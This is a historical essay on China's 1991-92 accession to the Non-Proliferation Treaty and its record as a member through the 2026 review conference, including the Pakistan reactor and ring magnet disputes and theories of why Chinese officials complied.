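The news about Algeria broke at a bad moment for China. Under most-favoured-nation status, the United States charged Chinese goods the same low tariffs as goods from most other trading partners. The president had to renew this status every year, and Bush had to decide by 3 June 1991. The Wisconsin Project noted that losing it could raise tariffs on Chinese goods as much as tenfold.

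Many members of Congress wanted to end the status or attach conditions to it because of China's human rights record and weapons exports. Biden called China a "rogue elephant among the community of nations" and wanted to link its trade status directly to its conduct on proliferation. Bush recommended renewal, and opponents tried to overturn his recommendation. On 27 June the Senate Finance Committee took up a bill on relations with China and a resolution to reject the president's recommendation (*Executive Committee Meeting*, 1991).

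The administration opposed revoking China's trade status but used the threat to press Beijing. In early May Robert Kimmitt, the under secretary of state for political affairs, met Vice Foreign Minister Liu Huaqiu in Beijing. Liu objected to any link between trade status and other disputes. Kimmitt replied that the White House would inevitably consider what China did about those disputes when making its decision. He said he hoped China would sign the NPT, but expressed more concern about its nuclear dealings with Pakistan. Liu countered that the United States refused to promise unconditionally not to use nuclear weapons against countries without them.

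Chinese leaders may not have felt this pressure as strongly as Americans supposed. In *US/China MFN* (1991), the British embassy in Peking reported on 28 August that the Chinese were still underestimating the administration's trouble with Congress. The embassy thought that American officials were most sensitive about nuclear matters and transfers of advanced weapons.

### France and the Bartholomew visit

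In early June 1991 France announced, without telling Beijing beforehand, that it would join the NPT. France had long behaved as though it were a member, so the announcement changed little in its own conduct. But it made China's position more awkward, because once France joined, China would be the only declared nuclear power outside the treaty. Chinese officials later said that the announcement affected the timing of their decision but not the decision itself, because the internal debate was already nearly over.

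Reginald Bartholomew, the State Department's senior arms control official, arrived in Beijing a few days later. In a speech at Yale University in May, Bush had called for China to join the NPT, and persuading it to do so was a major purpose of the visit. Bartholomew spent 11 hours with Liu Huaqiu. He also met Qian and General Liu Huaqing, a vice chairman of the commission that controls China's armed forces.

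On 18 June Bartholomew told reporters that China was "seriously considering" signing the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *China May Sign Pact Curbing A-Arms Spread, U.S. Official Says*. In Chinese diplomatic language, the phrase meant that a decision was near. China also indicated that it might join the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement to limit missile exports. It was less forthcoming about particular missile sales than about the treaty, which would change few of its current plans. Bartholomew warned that the United States would retaliate if China sold M-9 missiles to Syria or M-11 missiles to Pakistan, and said afterwards that "a lot of work remains".

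Washington still offered nothing definite in return. The July 1991 paper that mentioned the observers welcomed China's review of its NPT policy and said that the president had not certified China under the nuclear cooperation agreement. A copy of the paper is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Most-favoured-nation status for China impact on Hong Kong* (1991).

### Kaifu in Beijing

China gave the news to Japan first. Prime Minister Toshiki Kaifu was the first G7 leader to visit since the killings of 1989, and Japan wanted the visit to go well. The G7 had invited the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to its London summit that July. According to *Japanese Foreign Minister's Meeting with Chinese Foreign Minister* (1991), a Japanese diplomat told British officials that this made China more likely than in other years to feel isolated, so Tokyo planned to brief Beijing.

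Kaifu met Li Peng on the afternoon of 10 August 1991 and asked China to join the NPT. The two sides had reportedly worked out the answer in advance. According to the Japanese record in the Wilson Center's *Japan-China Summit Meeting (Arms Control and Disarmament)* (1991), Li replied that China was already carrying out the treaty in effect and that its own weapons were entirely for self-defence. He said China had decided "in principle" to join and would announce this straight after the meeting. He then asked Japan to urge some of the other nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, adding that "this is not a condition".

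In public Li said that China was joining to promote the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times noted in *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty* that he did not explain how. He also repeated that China had never engaged in or supported proliferation. A Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed that China would attach no conditions, and the White House said it had sought this "for a long time". The People's Daily, which had called the treaty a fraud in 1968, reported the decision on its front page the next day.

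During the visit, Kaifu also officially announced 129.6 billion yen, a little under $1 billion, for 22 projects, according to the Wilson Center's *Japan-China Summit Meeting (Outline) (Confidential)* (1991). This was one year's instalment of the existing five-year loan, so Japan had not created it as a reward for China's announcement on the treaty. But Kaifu also explained Japan's new aid principles, under which it would consider a country's military spending, arms trade and work on weapons of mass destruction. Li thanked Japan for its efforts to have Western measures against China lifted.

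Jiang Zemin, the Communist Party's general secretary, was franker when he met Kaifu later in the visit. Japan's ambassador summarised his remarks in *Cable No. 3008 from Ambassador Hashimoto Hiroshi (China)* (Hashimoto, 1991). Jiang said that China had made the announcement during the visit to show its trust in Kaifu. He also said that nuclear weapons played an important part in keeping world peace, and that although he would ideally like there to be none, idealism could not settle practical matters. This differed considerably from Li's public talk of complete destruction, though the cable is a summary and may not give Jiang's exact words.

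When Kaifu asked for support for a UN register of arms sales, Jiang quoted the proverb about magistrates and lamps that the People's Daily commentator had used against the NPT in 1968. Jiang was repeating the old complaint about unequal rules, but he now directed it at conventional arms sales instead of the treaty.

### From the announcement to the deposit

The words "in principle" left room for delay, but foreign governments treated the announcement as a promise they could hold China to. When the British prime minister, John Major, visited Beijing on 3 September, he told reporters that the talks had covered China's "commitment to accede", according to the John Major Archive's *Mr Major’s Press Conference in Peking* (1991).

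The US secretary of state, James Baker, went to Beijing in November. His officials supported China's decision to join but still worried about its nuclear dealings with Algeria, Iran and Pakistan. In talking points that Burr also describes, they suggested that he ask China not to send Algeria sensitive nuclear technology and to keep urging it to complete its safeguards agreement.

On 29 December the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the full legislature between its annual sessions, approved accession. The Los Angeles Times reported that foreign observers saw this as a major step towards satisfying Western demands on weapons control. Two days later China agreed to sell Pakistan a nuclear power reactor.

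China deposited its instrument of accession in London on 9 March 1992. The American list gives 17 March for the deposit in Washington, but the first deposit was enough to bind China. China had faced being left alone outside the treaty when France announced that it would join, but France did not do so until August.

### The statement China attached

China submitted a five-point statement with its instrument of accession to explain how joining was consistent with what it had said before. The statement, which Britain printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *First Supplementary List of Ratifications, Accessions, Withdrawals, Etc., for 1992* (1992), did not change China's obligations under the treaty.

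China opened its statement by saying that it had "all along" stood for the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons. It said it had decided to join to further that aim and in view of the wishes of the many countries without such weapons. It did not mention that it had spent two decades attacking the treaty, or that most of those countries had joined it long before.

China then repeated that it did not advocate, encourage or engage in proliferation or help other countries to develop nuclear weapons. The statement was in the present tense in English, as in Zhao's 1984 toast, and did not deny past help, although Li had denied it in August. China also endorsed the treaty's three aims of preventing proliferation, speeding up disarmament and promoting peaceful nuclear energy, and called them interrelated.

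The third point was closest to China's argument of the 1960s. China said that non-proliferation was "not an end in itself" but a step towards abolishing nuclear weapons, and that the countries with the largest arsenals should take the lead by halting tests, production and deployment and making drastic cuts. It had earlier treated superpower disarmament as a precondition for non-proliferation, but now said that the two should complement each other. It still claimed that proliferation could be checked "most effectively" only after substantial disarmament. This was a weaker claim than before, because it allowed that a non-proliferation treaty could do some good in the meantime.

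The statement also called for five further measures, most of which would have required little change in China's own policy.

| Measure China called for | China's own position in 1992 |
|---|---|
| All nuclear-weapon states promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and conclude an agreement on this | Had made the promise in 1964 |
| They promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries without them or nuclear-free zones, in a binding agreement | Already followed from its 1964 promise |
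| They support nuclear-free zones and accept obligations towards them | Had joined the protocols for Latin America and the South Pacific |
| States with nuclear weapons abroad bring them home | Had no known weapons abroad |
| The major space powers stop their arms race in space | Aimed mainly at the United States and the former Soviet Union |

Several of these were old requests that China had recently repeated. Liu had complained to Kimmitt about the lack of an unconditional promise to non-nuclear countries, and Li had asked Kaifu for help with promises of no first use. China joined without getting either. The measures would have had some value for countries without nuclear weapons, and a binding agreement would have restricted China too, but the statement did not make China's membership depend on them.

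China declared that Taiwan's signature and ratification of the treaty in China's name were "illegal and null and void". This declaration protected Beijing's claim to be the only government of China. Taken literally, it would also have cancelled Taiwan's promise not to build nuclear weapons, which Beijing had more reason than almost anyone to want kept. But the authorities in Taiwan said they would continue to abide by the treaty, and the United States regarded them as bound by it.

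## Conduct as a member, 1992 to 2026

Pakistan is the hardest test of China's conduct as an NPT member. When China joined, Pakistan was still building nuclear weapons and had no plans to join the treaty, and China's nuclear industry wanted Pakistan's business. The first dispute began before China had completed its accession.

### A reactor for Chashma

At the end of December 1991, two days after Chinese legislators approved accession to the treaty, China agreed to sell Pakistan a power reactor at Chashma. In January, according to cables published by the National Security Archive, American diplomats in Beijing welcomed the vote but expressed regret about the terms of the sale. China had offered IAEA safeguards on the reactor itself, but the United States wanted full-scope safeguards, which would also have opened Pakistan's weapons plants to inspectors.

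Wu Chengjiang, the Foreign Ministry's expert on proliferation, answered that the NPT did not require full-scope safeguards and that the reactor would help Pakistan's economy. He was right about safeguards, at least on a literal reading of the treaty. The American official insisted that Pakistan was a "proliferation concern". The worry was reasonable, since a government can move engineers trained at even a safeguarded reactor to weapons work, but it was an argument for a stricter rule than the one China was about to accept.

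Some Chinese buyers were willing to mislead other suppliers. A Chinese representative asked a German company to price cooling equipment for the Pakistani reactor. The company refused, because its government would not license the export without adequate safeguards. The representative then said he wanted the same equipment for a reactor that China would build later in the decade, and the company agreed to quote a price. When French diplomats complained about the Algerian reactor, the reply was, "We got caught this time in Algeria, but this will not happen again". The French were not reassured, since this could mean that China would either stop such sales or hide them better.

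China kept to the terms it had offered for Chashma. The first reactor there has operated under IAEA safeguards since 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, a 2015 study for the US Congress.

American officials had more serious complaints in 1992. Ronald Lehman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, visited Beijing in August and thanked China for joining the NPT, but said Washington was still worried about reports of Chinese involvement in Pakistan's weapons programme. In December, nine months after the accession, State Department officials listed China's "continuing activities" with that programme among their main concerns in a briefing paper for the incoming secretary of state, Warren Christopher. Helping the programme would have broken Article I. But the released copy of the paper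 has large gaps and does not identify the activities, so outsiders cannot judge the charge.

Pakistan built a reactor at Khushab, outside safeguards, to make plutonium for weapons. The Congressional Research Service cites trade press reports that China was suspected in 1994 of helping to build it. In 2000 some former American officials also suspected China of equipping a heavy water plant there. The Clinton administration denied that China was involved but said it did not know where the plant had come from, which weakens the denial. Help with either project would probably have been a breach, but there is little public evidence that China provided it.

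### The decision to make the treaty permanent

In the spring of 1995 the NPT's members met in New York to decide how long the treaty should last. China supported making it permanent, though it had come close to opposing this. Two years later Robert Einhorn, a State Department official responsible for non-proliferation, counted China's support among its positive steps in testimony published in the U.S. Senate's *Proliferation* (1997).

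Sha Zukang, the ambassador who in practice led the Chinese delegation, gave this account to Heilmann (2016) in *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang*. Sha had spent almost three years working with American envoys for an indefinite extension of the treaty and assumed that Beijing agreed. Just before the conference, he learned that opponents of an indefinite extension had won the internal debate and that China would support an extension of only 25 years. They argued that a permanent treaty would let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons for ever, and that rich countries had not kept their promise to help others with nuclear energy.

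Sha says he got the decision reversed after the delegation had reached New York, with three arguments:

- Many sponsors of the proposal for indefinite extension were small developing countries on good terms with China, and China should not oppose their wishes.
- A 25-year limit would tell other governments that they could start preparing now and possess nuclear weapons legally once the treaty ran out.
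- The proposal already had more sponsors than the simple majority it needed, so China could not stop it.

Only the second argument was about whether a permanent treaty would work better. The other two were about which countries China should side with and whether it could win.

Sha then lobbied Ali Alatas, the foreign minister of Indonesia, which led the Non-Aligned Movement of developing countries. He told Alatas that the extension was practically settled and that the movement should ask for something in return. The treaty's members made it permanent and adopted a set of political commitments, including a promise to conclude a ban on all nuclear tests. They also agreed, though not in a legally binding way, that new nuclear supplies to non-nuclear-weapon states should require full-scope safeguards. China had refused to place this condition on the Chashma sale.

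Sha was speaking 21 years later and gave himself the leading role. He also wrongly said that China joined the treaty in 1993 and the IAEA in 1980. But his main story is believable, partly because it shows his own government as divided and late to decide. It suggests that three years after China joined, an influential group in Beijing still wanted the treaty to have an end date.

### The ring magnets

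During those months, a Chinese state company was supplying parts to Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. The State Department later confirmed that a "Chinese entity" had transferred a large number of ring magnets between late 1994 and mid-1995. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2012), an earlier edition of the congressional study, identifies the seller as the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation. The company reportedly sold 5,000 magnets for about $70,000 to Abdul Qadeer Khan's laboratory at Kahuta. American intelligence experts believed Pakistan would use them in the bearings that support its centrifuges' spinning cylinders.

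Observers disagreed about how sensitive the magnets were. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions* described them as fairly simple items, of a kind also used in stereos and windscreen wipers, that Pakistan could probably make itself. Bill Gertz, who covered the affair for the Washington Times, stressed in an account published by the Hoover Institution that they were precision parts made of a special alloy. Both descriptions are partly true. Ring magnets are common, but these fitted Pakistan's centrifuges, so their maker must have had the specifications.

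The Washington Times broke the story on 5 February 1996. American law required sanctions if Christopher found that China had "willfully" exported such technology. That month he told the Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, to suspend financing for deals in China for a month while he gathered more information. The talks with Beijing continued until May. Broad sanctions would also have hurt American companies, including Boeing and the reactor maker Westinghouse, so officials considered punishing only the Chinese nuclear corporation, or imposing sanctions and then waiving them.

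The American government was divided over who in China had known about the sale. John Deutch, the director of central intelligence, reportedly told a White House meeting that Chinese officials at some level had probably approved it, and Defense Secretary William Perry agreed. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and the trade representative's office replied that there was no solid proof. Chinese negotiators would neither confirm nor deny the sale. They said any such deal would have been routine and unlikely to interest top officials, and assured the Americans that the central authorities had not known about it.

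The assurance may have been true of China's diplomats. The Foreign Ministry had gained a role in reviewing major nuclear contracts after the Algerian affair, but a $70,000 order was not major. It is much harder to believe that the nuclear industry did not know, because the seller belonged to the state nuclear corporation and the buyer was Pakistan's best-known weapons laboratory.

### Did the sale break the treaty?

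As a party to the NPT, China could no longer argue that the treaty did not apply to it. Its negotiators instead argued that ring magnets were not on the trigger list of exports that require safeguards. The Americans accepted this but said the sale violated the spirit of the treaty.

They could have made a stronger argument from the treaty's text. The trigger list serves Article III, which requires safeguards on nuclear exports. Article I has no such list, and it prohibits a nuclear-weapon state from helping others "in any way" to make nuclear weapons. Magnets for Kahuta's centrifuges clearly helped Pakistan do so. The difficult question was whether the help came from the Chinese state or only from a company it owned.

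The Clinton administration could decide on sanctions without answering that question. In testimony included in the U.S. Congress' *1996 Congressional Hearings* (1996), it said China's compliance with the NPT was legally distinct from a finding about a particular Chinese entity. It acknowledged that a finding on the magnets would raise questions about compliance, but said it had not concluded that China had broken the treaty. That September, the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* went slightly further, judging that certain transfers to Pakistan and Iran "may have violated" the treaty or American law. The public evidence makes a breach likely but does not prove it, because nobody outside China can show which officials knew. Even if none did, a failure to supervise its own nuclear exporter would mean that China was doing little to carry out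 Article I.

### The pledge of May 1996

On 10 May 1996 the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions. Christopher had concluded that a company owned by the Chinese government had sold the magnets, but that there was no proof senior officials knew. China issued its side of the settlement the next day. CNN's *Sanctions averted, China says it upholds nuclear treaty* (1996) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman repeated China's usual statement about not encouraging proliferation and added a new sentence: "China will not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities."

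This promise went further than the one China made in the 1980s, when it pledged not to help others develop nuclear weapons but never said publicly what counted as help. The new promise ruled out any help to a facility without safeguards, whatever the goods or the buyer's intentions. Kahuta had no safeguards, so a Chinese company would break the pledge by sending it even a magnet for a windscreen wiper. China also agreed not to sell ring magnets to such plants in future, although it did not admit to any past sale. The settlement contained no means of enforcement.

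The Los Angeles Times also described the deal as a promise not to cooperate with nuclear programmes in countries outside the NPT. The spokesman's published wording was narrower. China could still sell reactors to Pakistan, and did, as long as the reactors themselves were under safeguards.

Doubts about the pledge arose within months. In the autumn the Washington Times reported on a secret CIA memorandum about a special furnace and diagnostic equipment for Pakistan's nuclear facilities. According to a summary of the article by WISE, an anti-nuclear group in Amsterdam, the State Department had protested to China about the alleged delivery on 30 August. Leaked intercepts suggested that the company that had sold the magnets was still making deals with Pakistan, but it is unclear whether it completed them.

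Official American statements were also hard to reconcile. Einhorn told the U.S. Senate in April 1997 that the administration had raised concerns about some activities but had "no basis to conclude" that China had broken its pledge. Two months later the director of central intelligence reported to Congress that in the second half of 1996, after the pledge, China had been the "principal supplier" for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Both statements could be accurate if the supplies came from firms acting without Beijing's knowledge or did not go to unsafeguarded plants. The public version of the report does not give enough detail to tell.

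### Export rules and the certification

Einhorn told the senators that some of China's troublesome exports, such as its support for Pakistan's missiles, were deliberate policy. He said China also lacked an effective national system for controlling exports, so it might fail to stop a sale even when it wanted to. Central authorities seemed to approve sales of specialised nuclear equipment but did not necessarily review sales of dual-use goods.

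China began to deal with the second cause in 1997. On 10 September Premier Li Peng issued the country's first regulations on nuclear exports, and in June 1998 the government added rules for dual-use nuclear goods. Officials who wanted to stop a sale could now apply a law instead of relying on policy statements.

On 16 October 1997 China joined the Zangger Committee, the group of nuclear exporters that maintains the trigger list. The committee was easier to join than the Nuclear Suppliers Group because its members had to require safeguards only on what they exported, which China had already promised to do. The Nuclear Suppliers Group required full-scope safeguards in the recipient country as a condition of export. The same month, China promised not to start new nuclear cooperation with Iran.

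These steps came just before Jiang Zemin's summit with President Bill Clinton at the end of October. There Clinton promised to put the 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement into effect, and in January 1998 he made the certification that Congress had required. The administration told Congress in a classified report that, since the May 1996 pledge, "we have no direct evidence that China has transferred equipment or material" to Pakistan's unsafeguarded programme. A lack of direct evidence was a fairly low standard, since intelligence about secret sales is seldom direct. American reactor companies had also pressed hard for the decision. Some Republicans protested that China was still defying the NPT, but they could not overturn the decision.

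One episode suggests that the new system made a difference. In March 1998 the Christian Science Monitor reported that American intelligence had detected Chinese companies trying to sell equipment for the Iranian and Pakistani nuclear programmes. The United States apparently passed the information to China, which took steps to stop the deals. In the 1980s China had usually denied such accusations.

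India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and India cited China's nuclear ties with Pakistan as one of its reasons. China condemned the tests and voted for a Security Council resolution asking all states to prevent exports that could help either country's weapons programme. It continued its civilian nuclear cooperation with Pakistan.

American officials continued to report contacts between Chinese companies and Pakistan's weapons programme, though more cautiously over time. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote of "some contacts" in 1998. By late 2003 the director of central intelligence said only that he could not rule them out. But in February 2004 the head of military intelligence testified that Chinese entities "remain involved" with nuclear and missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran, in some cases without their government's knowledge. Even so, the contacts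 reported were a large change from the early 1980s, when China almost certainly gave Pakistan a bomb design. It is less clear how much of the change came from Chinese restraint, because Pakistan also needed less help.

### The suppliers' group and more reactors

In 2004 China applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose full-scope safeguards rule prohibited new reactor sales to Pakistan. On 5 May, shortly before the group decided on the application, China signed a contract to build a second reactor at Chashma. The group exempted the sale because the contract predated China's membership. The George W. Bush administration supported China's application despite objections in Congress.

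China agreed in 2008 to build two more reactors at Chashma and arranged their financing in 2010. The exemption for existing contracts did not obviously cover them. In September 2010, the Chinese Foreign Ministry claimed that they were "based on" a 2003 agreement with Pakistan. If a general agreement could exempt reactors that nobody had yet ordered, China could keep selling them to Pakistan indefinitely.

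The United States said the sales required an exception to the group's rules and decided to oppose one. In March 2011 Robert Blake, an assistant secretary of state, said in Beijing that new reactors would be "inconsistent" with China's commitments, but he also expressed support for Pakistan's energy needs. Washington did not press the matter much further, and China went ahead. In 2013 China reportedly promised two more reactors at Karachi, with a loan of $6.5 billion. The IAEA has since approved safeguards for a fifth reactor at Chashma.

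American objections were also less persuasive after 2008, when the suppliers' group, at Washington's urging, exempted India from the full-scope rule, although India too had nuclear weapons and was outside the NPT. Sha complained to Heilmann that this violated the Security Council resolution of 1998 and asked why anyone should negotiate new agreements if governments were ready to break them. His point about consistency was fair, but the group's members had agreed to India's exemption, while China relied on its own reading of an old agreement.

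None of these reactor sales broke the NPT under the literal reading of Article III that Wu had used in 1992. China therefore has a better record with the treaty than with the stricter rules of the suppliers' group, which it also chose to join. Those rules are voluntary, and they conflicted with a trade that China wanted to keep.

### China's language in 2026

China now presents itself as a defender of the NPT. *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's national report for the 2026 review conference, calls the treaty the cornerstone of the non-proliferation regime and claims that China has "always strictly honored" its obligations. The ring magnets make that claim hard to accept. The ministry can point to real changes since 1992, including 30 facilities that China has submitted for safeguards, a 2020 Export Control Law,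 and an Atomic Energy Law from January 2026 that prohibits all forms of proliferation.

The rules for nuclear exports have changed less. The ministry lists the same three principles that China announced in the 1980s, which still do not include full-scope safeguards. The ministry also calls on countries outside the treaty to join as non-nuclear-weapon states. It does not name Pakistan there, and mentions it only in a list of governments China has held consultations with.

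Chinese diplomats used to complain that the treaty was unfair, but they now complain more often that other governments are breaking it. *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China* (Shen, 2026) accuses a few countries of double standards and criticises the plan by the United States and Britain to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The submarines would run on weapons-grade uranium, and China says that transferring it contravenes the purpose of the NPT. But the uranium is for engines, and Article I prohibits help only with nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives. China's concern about safeguards is serious, although China itself probably gave Pakistan weapons-grade uranium for bombs.

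On 29 April 2026 Sun Xiaobo, China's head of arms control, asked for a treaty against the first use of nuclear weapons and a binding promise not to threaten countries without them, both of which China had requested when it joined the NPT. He also repeated that the countries with the largest arsenals should disarm first (Sun 2026, *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*). He dismissed an American proposal for talks among the nuclear powers as an attempt to shift responsibility, adding that China had "no interest" in such efforts.

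### The arsenal and the alleged test

Critics object that China is expanding its own arsenal while demanding that others disarm. In *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability*, Ashtakala (2026) argues that Beijing adopts the language of developing countries to escape scrutiny. She cites a US Defense Department estimate that China could have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China replies that it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires and that they are far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. They are far smaller, but nobody can check whether they are at the minimum, because the national report gives no number of warheads.

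The growth of China's arsenal breaks no limit in the NPT, but Article VI obliges China, as well as the two largest nuclear powers, to pursue negotiations on disarmament. China had a stronger case for waiting to negotiate when its arsenal was small and stable.

The charge about testing is weaker. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of carrying out nuclear explosive tests. The United States alleges that China conducted one in June 2020 and muffled the shock to hide it from seismic sensors, a technique known as decoupling. The organisation that monitors the test ban said its network recorded two very small events on 22 June 2020 but that it could not determine their cause with confidence. China called the accusations "outright lies". Ashtakala accepts that the public evidence is inconclusive but notes that China has restricted data from monitoring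 stations on its territory.

A secret test would have broken China's July 1996 testing moratorium and contradicted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which China signed that September but has not ratified. It would not have broken any specific prohibition in the NPT.

### How the 2026 conference ended

China was not the main reason the 2026 review conference failed. On 22 May its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put the final draft to a decision. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

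But the five nuclear-weapon states, China included, had already worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed or weakened between the first and last drafts. The removals included China's favourite proposal, no first use, and criticism of governments that were modernising and expanding their arsenals. In its closing remarks, the European Union still complained of China's "opaque nuclear build-up".

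On the last day, the United States proposed saving the part of the draft on improving the review process by adopting it separately. The draft had included a plan for members to question the nuclear-weapon states in person about their national reports at the next conference. Japan supported the proposal, but Russia opposed it and China objected to picking out one part of a package. Viet found no consensus. China's representative said the NPT was still the cornerstone of non-proliferation and disarmament. The next review conference is due in 2031.

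## Did Chinese officials come to accept the norm?

In April 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs urged all NPT members to uphold the treaty's "authority, validity and universality". A government can say this, and mostly keep its promises, without its officials accepting the norm behind the treaty, the shared standard that nuclear weapons should not spread to more states. In *Why Comply?*, Checkel describes two main camps of scholars who explain why governments follow international rules. One camp points to coercion and material incentives and the other to social learning, and Checkel thinks each explains something important.

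A government's conduct is easier to observe than its beliefs, but its beliefs help predict what it will do next. Officials who stopped helping Pakistan only to avoid sanctions might start again if the threat went away, while those who had come to think that new nuclear states were bad for China would still have a reason to hold back. But belief doesn't guarantee conduct. China's diplomats may have fully accepted the norm by 1995, when a state company was selling ring magnets to Kahuta.

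### Johnston's three processes

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston has made the most detailed case that Chinese officials were socialized, meaning that taking part in institutions with others changed their conduct or beliefs without threats or payments. *Social States* (Johnston 2007) argues that they accepted more restrictive arms control commitments between 1980 and 2000 because they were spending more time in international security institutions. Johnston chose China as a hard case because its leaders were used to thinking of world politics as a struggle for power and were new to these institutions.

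Johnston divides socialization into mimicking, social influence and persuasion. Ambrosetti (2010), in a French review of Johnston's book *Social States*, explains how Johnston matches these three types to his cases.

Cautious newcomers who don't yet know the rules mimic everyone else. In 1980, China joined the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that then had 40 members. Its diplomats learned to prepare working papers as other delegations did, and to argue about technical points instead of making speeches. They could do this without changing their minds about nuclear weapons, but this work created offices and careers in Beijing that depended on China's continued participation.

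Under social influence, officials change course because they want a group's approval or fear its disapproval, even if they still think the group is wrong. Johnston's main example is the nuclear test ban. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing, and some of the criticism came from outside the West. When Beijing announced a moratorium in July, it said it was partly responding to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons. China signed the ban that September, although its military and scientific establishment had deep reservations, according to Gill and Medeiros in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*.

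Johnston tells a similar story about landmines. In 1996 China accepted tighter international standards for making them, although its army earned money from selling them. It then refused to sign the Ottawa Convention, a ban on anti-personnel mines that campaign groups had driven largely outside the usual diplomatic channels. Chinese officials were also fairly insensitive to criticism of their human rights record. Disapproval seems to have influenced them only when it came from governments whose good opinion they wanted, in a setting they accepted.

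Persuasion means that officials change their beliefs about cause and effect or about what is right. Johnston's example is the ASEAN Regional Forum, where governments from Asia and the Pacific discuss security. He argues that taking part convinced Chinese officials that countries in the region could become safer by cooperating. Ambrosetti finds this the least convincing of the cases, because it relies on official speeches and press coverage and Chinese leaders may simply have seen the forum as a way to resist American pressure.

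Ambrosetti also argues more broadly that Johnston separates status too neatly from material power. The test ban supports this criticism. Gill and Medeiros recount that Japan suspended its grant aid after China's test of May 1995. After China stopped testing and signed the ban, Japan opened talks on about $5.3 billion in new loans, and in March 1997 it announced that it would restore the grants. China therefore faced a financial cost as well as embarrassment, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to its decision.

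### Extending the account to the NPT

The NPT is not one of Johnston's main cases, so applying his account to it is an extension, and it is also a weaker test. Johnston looked for cooperation that went against a country's interest in power, because a government that gives up something valuable without being rewarded or threatened probably has some other motive. The test ban fits this fairly well. According to Gill and Medeiros, it was the first time China had agreed in a multilateral treaty to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions. The NPT put no cap on China's arsenal and helped to keep Japan from building nuclear weapons. Officials with entirely traditional views could have favoured joining, so the accession alone is little evidence of what they believed.

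Other evidence could still separate the possibilities.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | What should happen when the pressure or audience is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Mimicking | Officials adopt procedures and offices before they have firm views on proliferation | Routines continue, but few people defend them on their merits |
| Social influence | Policy moves when China is isolated among governments it cares about | Support weakens, and officials are less enthusiastic in private |
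| Persuasion | Officials change their arguments among themselves before the policy changes | Support lasts even when it becomes costly |
| Incentives | Policy follows offers and threats | Conduct returns to what it was |

Private records from before 1991 would be the best evidence of whether Chinese officials were persuaded, but Beijing has released none. The remaining evidence is who met whom, a few private remarks to foreigners, and China's later behaviour.

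### The Geneva generation

China had very few arms control specialists when it entered the Conference on Disarmament. The Foreign Ministry's disarmament division began in 1982 with five officials. It posted small teams to Geneva and New York, and in 1983 it created the post of special ambassador for disarmament, which gave China the same kind of representative as other members. The first ambassador, Qian Jiadong, had no background in arms control, but he was a former secretary to Zhou Enlai, and senior political and military leaders trusted him.

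From about 1982, the army's intelligence department sent officers to join the diplomats in the Geneva delegation. More than twenty went over the next two decades, and they wrote analyses for senior commanders. The defence industry sent researchers from its technical information centre. One retired diplomat recalled that his first trip to Geneva was also the first time he met Chinese colleagues from the army and the weapons industry who worked on arms control. Foreign meetings were thus helping to create an arms control community inside a bureaucracy whose branches seldom talked to each other.

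Some of these people also studied in the United States. In the early 1980s, Stanford University began inviting Chinese officials and officers for a year of research, and several of them set up China's first arms control programmes when they returned. Pan Zhenqiang, a military academic, spent a year at Stanford and served on the Geneva delegation in 1982. He later argued in one of China's first books on arms control that research in the field mattered to the army and to national security.

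The nuclear industry encountered the norm differently, through the IAEA. After China joined the agency in 1984, Chinese officials attended its yearly General Conference as members, and industry experts first began paying attention to safeguards on exports, reactor safety and non-proliferation controls. This probably taught them what other suppliers expected, but the industry still built an unsafeguarded reactor in Algeria.

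All this contact fits mimicking well, but much of it had little to do with the NPT. The Conference on Disarmament spent the early 1980s on the superpower arms race, chemical weapons and promises not to use nuclear weapons against countries without them. More than 50 specialists attended China's first large arms control conference, at Beidaihe in October 1986, but they mainly discussed the arms race and President Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. The organisers published the papers for internal readers under a title that translates as "The International Arms Control Struggle and China". The word "struggle" does not suggest that the participants had come to see arms control as a shared project.

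### The scientists

China's nuclear weapons designers joined these discussions only in the late 1980s. They met foreigners mainly at a seminar that China held every two years from 1988 with ISODARCO, an international school on disarmament based in Rome. Fifty-eight Chinese and 8 foreigners attended in 1988, 85 Chinese and 24 foreigners in 1992, and 97 Chinese and 50 foreigners in 2000.

The US National Academy of Sciences began separate talks with Chinese experts in 1988. Eight came to the first meeting and 28 to the third, in 1992. By then the group included Qian Jiadong and Zhu Guangya, a nuclear physicist who headed the defence industry's science committee. The Chinese side's preparatory meetings grew into a forum where 10 to 20 leading specialists from different agencies discussed arms control every month or two.

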